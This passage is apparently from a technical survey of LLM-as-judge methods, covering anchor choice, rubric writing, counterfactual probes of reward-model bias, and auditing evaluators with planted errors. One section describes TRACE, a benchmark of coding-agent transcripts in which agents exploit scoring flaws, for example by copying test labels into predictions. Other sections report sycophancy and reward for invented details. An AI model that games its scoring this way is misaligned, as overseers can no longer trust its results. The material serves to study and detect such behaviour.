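Easy foils inflate results whether the judge compares answers side by side or scores them separately. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs in the side-by-side test included a deliberately unhelpful answer, so the 61.2% is too optimistic for choosing between two serious attempts. In Landesberg's main test, which used separate scores, adding such answers raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% with the same judge and prompts, and raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels from 0.47 to 0.82.

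Even the correlation of 0.47 was misleading, because 81% of the variation in the reference labels was between prompts. A judge can get a fair correlation by noticing that some prompts tend to receive poor answers, which doesn't help it choose among the answers to one prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

As a compromise, a judge could score answers separately and directly compare only those that tie for first place. Style could then decide only among answers the judge already considers about equally good. But with scores as coarse as GPT-5's, nearly every prompt would need a direct comparison.

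### The anchor as a shared foil

The number of comparisons grows quickly when every model is compared with every other. With 22 models and 750 prompts, there are 231 pairs of models and 173,250 comparisons. Many benchmarks therefore pick one model as the anchor and compare the others only with it, which takes fewer than 17,000 comparisons. The anchor's answers serve as the foils for every other model.

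In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 user requests. Five language models acted as judges. For each anchor and judge, the researchers ranked the models by their results against the anchor. They compared this ranking with one based on comparing every pair of models on every request (173,250 comparisons), and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

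With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, agreement with the human ranking (τ) was 0.505 for the best anchor and 0.200 for the worst. The judge's ranking therefore put about 75% of model pairs in the same order as people did with the best anchor, and 60% with the worst. For the other four judges, the gap in τ between the best and worst anchors was 0.18 to 0.23.

Changing the judge affected agreement with people no more than changing the anchor did. When every model was compared with every other, agreement ranged from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best, a gap of 0.18. But the researchers tried 22 anchors and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. The human ranking is also a noisy measure for 22 models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, for example, Qwen3 235B was one of the worst anchors when measured against the full set of comparisons,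 but the second best when measured against people.

The pattern for very strong and very weak anchors is clearer. The table shows three anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Anchor | Strength among the 22 models | Agreement with all comparisons | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 0.827 | 0.448 |

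OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so using it as the anchor on those requests does little to rank the other models. A very weak anchor does little to rank them either, because nearly all of them beat it.

The arithmetic is simple if the judge reports only wins and losses. Suppose that a share p of the models beats the anchor on some request. Two models picked at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about

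2p(1 − p).

The chance that two models get different verdicts against the same anchor is 50% when half the models beat the anchor, 18% when a tenth of them do, and zero when none do. The judges in the study could also call a win or loss slight or clear, which separates more models. Even so, two models got different verdicts against o3 only 45% of the time. The best anchor by this measure, o3 Mini, reached 61%.

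Requests on which two models get the same verdict don't help rank them, so a poor anchor effectively shrinks the benchmark. Suppose the better of two models wins only 55% of the requests on which their verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting this difference reliably takes 617 such requests, which means a benchmark of about 1,012 requests with o3 Mini as the anchor, or 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750, so it is too small to detect this difference reliably with either anchor.

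The researchers recommend doing without an anchor where possible. With three models, comparing all the pairs takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside anchor. If the question is whether a new method improves on an old one, the judge should compare the two directly. A full ranking of many models needs an anchor from the middle of the group, so a ranking of leading models needs a leading model as its anchor. Ten requests were enough to identify the least informative anchors in their data, so a builder can check a candidate anchor on a small sample before running the whole benchmark.

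### Transcripts in groups

A monitor can also read several transcripts side by side. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* with TRACE, a benchmark of 517 transcripts of a coding agent working with a user. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. The agent behaves properly in 249 transcripts and in the rest exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, for example by copying a test set's correct labels into a model's predictions. The benchmark covers 54 kinds of exploit.

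GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. This score, which the paper calls a detection rate, is the average of two F1 scores, one for guilty transcripts and one for innocent ones. An F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the cases in a category and is usually right when it assigns a case to that category. On the 517 transcripts, tossing a coin would score about 50% and never flagging anything would score about 33%. By this measure, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than a coin toss when it judged transcripts alone and only moderately better than one when it judged them in groups.

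Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 points when it saw transcripts in groups of ten. On single transcripts, everything it flagged was a real exploit, but it missed most exploits. Seeing other transcripts may have helped it recognize what was unusual about the ones with exploits. But a judge that receives ten transcripts may also expect some to contain exploits and so flag more readily. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and someone who only needs a more sensitive monitor could get one more easily by lowering the threshold for flagging.

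The researchers varied the size and make-up of the groups and measured how well each model, acting as judge, identified the kind of exploit. Showing five transcripts instead of one helped all the models considerably, but showing ten added little more. All the models also did better as the share of innocent transcripts rose from 25% to 90%. Innocent transcripts show the judge what ordinary work looks like, and an exploit can look ordinary when most of the other transcripts also contain exploits.

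During reinforcement learning, a successful exploit tends to spread. If eight of ten attempts at a task tamper with the tests, a judge that compares them with each other may be less likely to notice the tampering. The builder could add transcripts that people have already checked and found free of exploits, so that the judge always has some legitimate work to compare against.

### Rubrics written from comparisons

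Comparisons can influence a judge's later verdicts as well, if someone uses them to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 write a separate rubric for each prompt and a smaller model check answers against it. If criterion i has weight w_i, and V_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the answer's score is

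r = Σ w_i V_i / Σ w_i.

GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then received two answers and added or changed criteria based on how they differed. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that an answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did.

A criterion that both answers meet adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't break a tie, and looking for differences between the answers won't reveal it. For example, if both answers cite only real papers, the comparison won't suggest a criterion that cited papers must be real. Leaving that criterion out doesn't affect the ranking of those two answers, but a language model trained with the rubric could start inventing citations and lose no points for it. The criteria written from the prompt alone give some protection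 if one of them happens to cover citations.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare very good answers because training depends most on how the reward model ranks those. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ideal trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability before training and β sets how strongly training holds the model back from changing. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gains about 55 times as much weight as one that scores 0.5. Mistakes in ranking poor answers therefore have little effect, while an overrated answer near the top can become very common.

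The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the finished rubrics led to the same choice as GPT-4.1's, for pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones. The last column shows how often a model trained with the rubrics on health questions beat a fixed opponent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Pairs used to refine each rubric | Strong answers | Weak answers | Win rate after training |
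|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The researchers counted ties as errors, so accuracies below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may also come from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong rankings. Going from one great pair to four gave GPT-4.1 more chances to revise, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of foil quality. Comparing one good pair with one great pair does isolate it, but with 1,000 prompts, the difference of 3.6 points could still be partly due to chance.

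GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided which answers were better, so the accuracies show how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's own preferences. Results on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, provide some outside support. The trained model's score there rose from 0.30 with the initial rubrics to 0.35 with the last kind in the table.

### Keeping style out of the rubric

Two answers usually differ in length and format as well as content, so a model that writes criteria by comparing them may include criteria about headings or bullet points. Checking that the rubric reproduces known preferences doesn't solve this, because the better answer often has more formatting too.

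Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, rely partly on such a check. A language model first lists the strengths and faults of the chosen and rejected answers, with quotations as evidence, and then writes a short rubric from the contrast. The researchers discard the rubric if a judge using it picks the wrong answer. They argue that rubrics should be short because many criteria in an existing dataset were redundant. When they deleted one or two at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by less than half a point.

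An 8-billion-parameter judge guided by these rubrics scored 81.1% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the faulty answer has the richer style. Most conventional reward models in the same comparison scored around 50%. But another judge of the same size, which reasons in writing without such rubrics, scored 76.1%, so the rubrics probably explain only a small part of the first judge's lead over the conventional models.

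In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to exclude style explicitly. Their judge lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. Factual errors, faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions are material. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers, and gives a verdict.

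A larger model wrote training examples for this judge. While writing the criteria, it saw a list of the differences between the answers but not the answers themselves. This made it harder to choose a winner first and then invent criteria to justify the choice. The trained judge lacks this protection because it does everything in one pass with both answers in view.

The researchers then trained the judge further with reinforcement learning. The judge earned a reward only if its verdict was right, and the size of the reward depended on how well its reasons matched reference reasons from the larger model. The researchers also limited how many reasons could count. Without that limit, the judge listed eight differences per pair instead of three, apparently because a longer list was more likely to include a match.

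| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts on the wrong grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Plus reward for right verdicts | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Plus reward for right verdicts and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict raised the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, as one would expect if the judge had learned to rely on style. The RM-Bench result is better evidence than the last column, because it depends only on the verdicts. In the last column, "wrong grounds" means grounds that don't match the reference reasons, and the full method trained the judge to match reasons of this kind.

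*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed criterion by its effect on answers. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a model proposes the criterion that an answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. The method writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. This edit may leave only "Answer: (C)", which looks worse because it gives no reasons. The criterion then seems useful, but the edit has removed the whole explanation, not just its division into steps.

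The method therefore also runs a comparison in the other direction. It writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, such as one that picks 29 in a single step because 3 divides both of the other numbers. It then edits this answer to meet the criterion by splitting the check into two steps. The edited answer is no better than the original, so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if the answer that meets it wins both comparisons.

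Yang and colleagues used the finished rubrics to choose between answers in nine test sets from three benchmarks, including RM-Bench. Each method generated its rubrics without access to those answers.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 71.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 76.0% |
| Rubrics on Trial, judging revisions by the rubric text | 74.3% |
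| Rubrics on Trial, only removing the feature from a good answer | 76.1% |
| Rubrics on Trial, only adding the feature to a good answer | 77.3% |
| Rubrics on Trial, both comparisons | 79.2% |

Each comparison helped on its own, and adding the feature to an already good answer helped slightly more than removing it. Reading a rubric is evidently a poor way to judge it. In a separate test, the researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench. A language model identified the better rubric 40% of the time when it read only the rubrics, but 91% of the time when it compared answers written to fit each one.

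The method rejects a criterion if the language model comparing the two versions doesn't judge that it improves the answer. If that model favors answers with headings, a criterion that requires headings can pass both comparisons and enter the rubric. Direct comparison may make this more likely, because style strongly swayed the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments. Before using such a rubric, a builder could check that harmless formatting changes don't change the scores.

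## Probing a reward model by changing one attribute

Before using a reward model for training, a developer might want to know whether adding references to an answer raises its reward even when the answer doesn't need them. The developer can make counterfactual rewrites that change only the references, then measure how much the reward changes. Unlike a crossed design such as RM-Bench's, this doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, and it shows the size of the effect as well as its direction.

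### Why average rewards mislead

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can't measure an attribute's effect by simply comparing the average reward of answers that have it with the average of those that lack it. If the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more typos, the difference between the averages reflects both sentiment and typos.

Suppose a reward model scores film reviews by the formula

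reward = 2 + 1 (if the review is positive) + 0.4 (if it has no typos).

Making a review positive always adds 1 to its reward. But if 90% of the positive reviews and only 40% of the negative ones are free of typos, the average rewards are 3.36 and 2.16, which suggests an effect of 1.2. If sentiment had no effect on the reward, the averages would still differ by 0.2, and collecting more reviews with the same imbalance in typos would not remove that difference.

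The quantity to measure is the average treatment effect (ATE), a term from causal inference. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be an answer with the attribute and Y(0) the same answer without it, identical in every other respect. With R for the reward and E for the average over prompts and answers,

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Averaging only over answers that originally have the attribute gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over those that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The two can differ a lot. Suppose that 20% of answers have references, mostly answers to medical questions, and that the references add an average of 1.5 to their reward. The other 80% are mostly casual advice, and adding references would raise their reward by an average of 0.1. The ATT is 1.5, the ATU is 0.1, and the ATE is their weighted average, 0.38. The ATU is the relevant estimate for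 a developer who worries that training will spread references to answers that don't need them.

### Rewriting twice

A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so a language model has to write the other, and it tends to change more than the attribute. GPT-4o, for example, usually corrects typos even when told to change only that attribute.

RATE deals with this by rewriting every answer twice, first to switch the attribute, for instance from positive to negative, and then to switch it back. It compares the rewards of the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both sides of the comparison have been through the rewriter. Averaging these differences over the answers that began with the attribute gives the ATT, and averaging over the rest gives the ATU.

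The table applies this to two reviews with typos, using the formula above and a rewriter that always fixes typos.

| Original | Original's reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 | 3.4 − 2.4 = 1.0 |
| Negative | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 − 2.0 = 1.4 | 3.4 − 2.4 = 1.0 |

With one rewrite, correcting the typos makes the measured effect too small for the positive review and too large for the negative one. If typos were equally common in both groups, these errors would cancel in the ATE, but not in the ATT or ATU. If only the positive reviews had typos, and the groups were equally large, the estimated ATE would be 0.8.

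A published sample shows the same thing with a real reward model. The original answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o was asked to make this more positive, it explained the service instead, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When it was asked to make the text negative again, it kept the explanation, and the reward was 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give an estimated effect of 0.031 for positive sentiment. RATE compares the two rewrites, which gives 0.014.

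### When the correction fails

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects are equally likely in both directions. The second is that these side effects add to the reward independently of everything else. If r(1) and r(0) are the rewards with and without the attribute, apart from side effects, and s is the average contribution of the side effects, then the expected difference is

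[r(1) + s] − [r(0) + s] = r(1) − r(0).

The first assumption fails if a side effect occurs in only one direction. In another sample, the original answer describes what a criminal justice degree can do, and in the negative rewrite the degree is "unable to" do it. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE attributes the difference of 0.070 to sentiment, but the negative version is presumably also false. Rewriting twice can't separate the effect of sentiment from the effect of falsehood, because the second rewrite removes both.

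The second assumption fails if the side effects interact with the attribute. Suppose that removing typos adds 0.4 to a negative review's score but 0.8 to a positive one's. For a review with typos, the true effect of sentiment is still 3 − 2 = 1. RATE compares two clean versions and gets 3.8 − 2.4 = 1.4, which is the effect for clean text rather than for the original.

### How well it works

To test RATE where they knew the right answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward, so the true effect should be close to zero. As they misspelled more words, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite method both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In one review, fixing the typos raised the reward from −7.6 to −5.6, and changing the opening back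 left it at −5.6.

They also measured the effect of length on a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from comparing averages closely followed this correlation. The estimate from a single rewrite did much better but drifted as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate hardly changed.

With actual reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One reward model they tested was developed to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it reduced length bias less than the averages suggested and may have started to penalize complexity. The method is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

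### Comparing the effect with human preferences

An effect on the reward isn't necessarily a bias, because people may like the attribute too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed people pairs made with RATE. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 questions for each attribute, and three people judged every pair.

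The models preferred the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers then tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, added the trait to the rejected answer, and trained the models on the result. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models had rewarded lists about as much as people favored them, and sycophancy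 slightly less. Since the trait appeared only in the foils, training lowered its reward whether or not it had been too high.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

Researchers chose the attribute to test in all these experiments, but a reward model may also respond to attributes that nobody would think to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose the attributes. It reads several answers to a question along with their rewards and suggests attributes that the higher-scoring answers share. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute. The method looks for attributes that raise the reward but make answers worse in the judgment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model then writes variations on the most promising ones, and the cycle repeats.

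The researchers applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. For questions about politics, they found that the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with three spaces between words. The first proposal was spelling mistakes, because one sampled answer contained a typo, but these lowered the reward. The second was repeated words, which lowered it further. The third was extra spacing, which raised it.

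A more worrying result came from questions about made-up events. The search found that the reward model scored answers higher when they included uncited quotations attributed to a named official, so the researchers tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.5 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred in the Bradley-Terry model. But the judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time.

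The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of these held up on new questions with three different rewriters. Some are debatable as biases, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer who is in distress. The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial preferences, the first round of proposals included them most reliably if some sampled answers had the attribute and others lacked it. A bias that the search finds may never matter in training, because a language model that never writes triple spaces can't be rewarded for them.

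*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to explain individual preferences. Given two answers, the model proposes behaviors that might explain why one got a higher reward, such as answering the question before giving any context. A rewriter adds each behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for training the explainer, and the rest become the foils.

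Passing both tests is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose a behavior raises the reward by e, and the rewriter's side effects change it by s whether the behavior is added or removed. Adding the behavior then changes the reward by e + s, and removing it changes the reward by −e + s. Both tests succeed only if e is larger than the absolute value of s. The table shows how often proposed explanations passed both tests for three reward models. The explainer is a version of Qwen3-4B.

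| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

If rewards rose and fell at random, 25% of explanations would pass. The trained explainer clearly does better, but more than half of its explanations still fail. Some that pass may also be wrong. In one example, the rewriter tested direct answering by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a confused reply to the question "Why can cattle fly?" The reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the addition also made the reply more accurate.

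He and colleagues used the explainer to find six likely biases in RM-Mistral, including padding, confident wording and repeating the user's details back to them. They then added these traits to rejected answers and trained the reward model on the new pairs. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The model's score on a second benchmark rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the targeted pairs, but only to 70.1% with ordinary data.

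### Using rewrites during training

DynaCF uses rewrites to decide how much a reward model should learn from each training pair. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply simple rules to the chosen answer that change its formatting, wordiness or tone but keep its content, and leave the rejected answer alone. They then measure how far the gap between the two rewards shifts and how often the preference flips. The pair's weight in training is

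weight = max(0.1, 1 − average shift − μ × flip rate),

where μ sets the penalty for flips. Suppose the chosen answer scores 3.0 and the foil 2.5, and that removing the headings lowers the chosen answer's score to 2.3. The gap shifts by 0.7 and the preference flips. The shift alone cuts the weight to 0.3, and the flip lowers it further, though never below 0.1.

DynaCF raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is only chance level, on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the faulty answer has the richer style. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on these pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy pairs stayed within 0.2 points, unlike with the reweighting in *Patterning in Practice*.

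The full method recalculates the weights throughout training. When the researchers instead calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard pairs, worse than with no weights. Measurements taken before a reward model has learned any preferences can't show which pairs it will later judge by their style.

Crome, the method by Srivastava and colleagues that includes tied pairs, also turns the rewrites into training pairs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The researchers keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Nobody has to list the irrelevant traits, a considerable advantage because there are far more of them.

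With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, Crome raised the average RewardBench score of a standard reward model from 79.1% to 85.5%, and its safety score from 69.3% to 84.1%. A rival method called RRM did better on the harder chat pairs, scoring 69.2% to Crome's 65.8%. On reWordBench, a Crome model that compares two answers directly beat its rivals on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording. The method depends on the language model's list of relevant qualities, and a quality missing from the list gets no training pairs of its own.

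### Which biases remain

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, probed five reward models, including the leading Skywork model, and tried to remove the biases they found without retraining. Their repair works on the list of activations h that the reward model computes for an answer just before it gives a reward. They average h over texts with a trait, subtract the average over texts without it, and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then replace h with

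h′ = h − (p · h)p,

which no longer varies along p. If the reward is w · h, this removes the term (w · p)(p · h) from it.

| Bias | What the probe found | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favored long correct answers, while several newer ones penalized them | The gap narrowed without a loss of accuracy |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt | The penalty shrank in all five models |
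| Position | The order of the options affected every model, with deviations of 2% to 28% | The variation shrank significantly in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models favored a wrong answer that the user had suggested in 24% to 63% of cases | Wrong agreement fell only at the cost of right agreement or some other loss |

The result for length suggests that developers have overcorrected. Several newer reward models were less likely to prefer the correct answer to a 184-word wrong answer when the correct answer was long (477 words on average) than when it was short (171 words). The repairs had little effect on general ability, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3% at most.

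Agreement with the user was the most serious bias that persisted. Fein and colleagues counted only questions that each reward model got right when the user suggested nothing, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these errors. A user's suggestion is often correct, and the tendency to agree seems to be mixed up with useful information in the reward model's activations, so removing a single direction removes both.

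They also found that rewards correlate slightly with how closely an answer resembles the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. This part of the study compared existing answers instead of rewriting them, so differences in quality may explain some of the correlation, just as typos distorted the comparison of film reviews.

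A more flexible repair may do better. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues use rewrites to locate several traits in a reward model's activations, with a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share. For each new dataset, the method edits the reward model for the traits that most affect its scores, without using data on which answers people prefer. On pairs where style conflicts with the human choice, average accuracy across five reward models rose by 18 points, and one model improved from 20% to 56%. Researchers still have to list the traits in advance.

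### The instruction defines the attribute

Rewriting an answer to be "more helpful" measures whatever the rewriter takes helpfulness to be. Reber and colleagues point out that the instruction "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" measures something more specific, which probably also includes length. They recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instruction until the attribute changes as intended. This takes judgment, because no reference standard exists for a good rewrite.

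Some texts have no sensible version with the attribute switched. One answer asked whether the user wanted folded clothes to be "always the same size" or "perfectly square". After two rewrites for sentiment, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Any change in reward then mostly reflects the strange wording.

When the attribute is length, the result can depend heavily on the instruction for lengthening the text. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reward model that prefers this version may be responding to the new information or the technical vocabulary. Padding the sentence with repetition would test something else and could easily give the opposite result. Findings about "length bias" from different studies are therefore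 hard to compare without reading the rewrites.

The developer who wants to measure the effect of references faces the same problem. A rewriter told only to add references may invent them, and the probe will then measure the effect of invented references. It would be better to give the rewriter real papers to insert. Running the probe once with papers that support the answer and once with papers on unrelated subjects would show whether the reward model scores them differently.

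## Auditing a foil set for an oversight model

A team that has finished its test for faulty citations may want to use it to choose the evaluator that will supervise a new model. By this point, someone should have checked the labels and looked for artifacts. Someone who didn't build the set should then audit it to judge how well a good score on the whole set predicts that an evaluator will catch the errors it encounters in use.

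### A coverage table

The auditor can start by counting the foils by type of error, source and severity. The table shows these counts for an imaginary set of 500 foils. Each cell gives the number of subtle, clear and blatant errors, in that order.

| Type of error | Planted by a script | Written by a model told to err | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | 0 / 60 / 200 | 9 / 20 / 10 | 3 / 10 / 8 |
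| Real authors, invented title | 10 / 30 / 20 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 8 / 10 / 3 |
| Real paper that doesn't support the claim | 0 / 10 / 10 | 3 / 6 / 2 | 30 / 15 / 4 |
| Missing citation | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 0 |

The counts show several problems before anyone runs an evaluator. Invented papers make up 64% of the set but only 21% of the natural errors, and most of the planted ones are blatant. Nobody planted a missing citation, so the set has only the nine that occurred naturally. The harmless changes need their own table, because an evaluator might handle a reworded title well and a reworded claim badly.

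Severity needs a separate definition for each type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors of four types at three levels of severity in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. A subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, a clear one misattributes a method, and a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. In the general issues category, a subtle error may be only a typo. The researchers therefore warn against comparing severities across types.

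The design gives each paper three altered copies with four errors each, so that every combination of error type and severity occurs once per paper. This produced 357 errors instead of 360 because one paper had too few equations. A fourth, unaltered copy of each paper is used to count false alarms.

### Mutation testing of a judge

In mutation testing, a test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The kill ratio is the share of mutants killed, and the surviving mutants show which faults the tests overlook. An auditor can apply the same method to an evaluator, with planted errors as the mutants and the detection rate as the kill ratio.

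Delcourt and colleagues tested three language models, with two prompts each, as judges that compare a diagram of a software system with a written description of it. The diagrams show classes (kinds of things, such as a library), their attributes and the relationships between them. The researchers planted 11 types of defect, which gave 547 altered diagrams.

| Change to the diagram | Detected |
|---|---|
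| Remove an attribute | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse the direction of a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible class that the description doesn't justify | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible attribute that the description doesn't justify | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a class that concerns technical implementation | 86.6% |
| Add an attribute that concerns technical implementation | 92.6% |
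| Add a class from an unrelated subject | 95.8% |
| Add an attribute from an unrelated subject | 97.8% |

The judges detected 82% of the defects overall, but that figure depends on how many easy types the set includes. Leaving out the two types from unrelated subjects would lower the average of the 11 detection rates by about 3.5 points. Delcourt and colleagues suggest keeping these two types as a separate check of basic ability.

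Judges that list more complaints catch more defects by luck. Each judge in this study returned a list of complaints, and a program counted the defect as detected if any complaint was close enough in meaning to a description of it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex had almost the same detection rate, 86.6% and 87.1%. But when people checked the models' complaints about ten unaltered diagrams, only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3 Codex's.

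Suppose each baseless complaint has a 5% chance of matching the planted defect. A judge that makes five of them will match it 23% of the time, and one that makes twenty will match it 64% of the time. An auditor can measure how often this happens by comparing a judge's complaints about the unaltered item with the description of the defect. The unaltered item doesn't have the defect, so any match is a coincidence. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *ENGTRACE* for a program that looks for the right intermediate values in solutions to engineering problems. When they gave the program the values from a different version of the same problem, it still found up to 17.5% of them in wrong solutions.

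### Omissions and misstated rules

Removals were the hardest changes for the diagram judges, and a test of AI peer review found something similar. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged that either was missing.

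An earlier version of the test had been too easy, and Litvak made it harder partly by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A foil set made only by altering existing text would not reveal that a system fails to notice missing text. But omissions are harder to label, because whether a missing sentence is a fault depends on what readers of that kind of paper expect. Litvak only spot-checked the errors. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments (512 for the best and 125 for the worst), and the test did not measure how many of those comments were wrong.

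Gull and colleagues found another weakness by planting two types of error in correct solutions. In 60 solutions, they changed one digit of an intermediate value. In another 60, they misstated a rule or formula but left every number unchanged. For instance, one solution defines the hydraulic radius of a channel as its perimeter divided by its area, but the calculation below correctly divides the area by the perimeter. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and did not flag the original.

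| Judge | Changed digit | Misstated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
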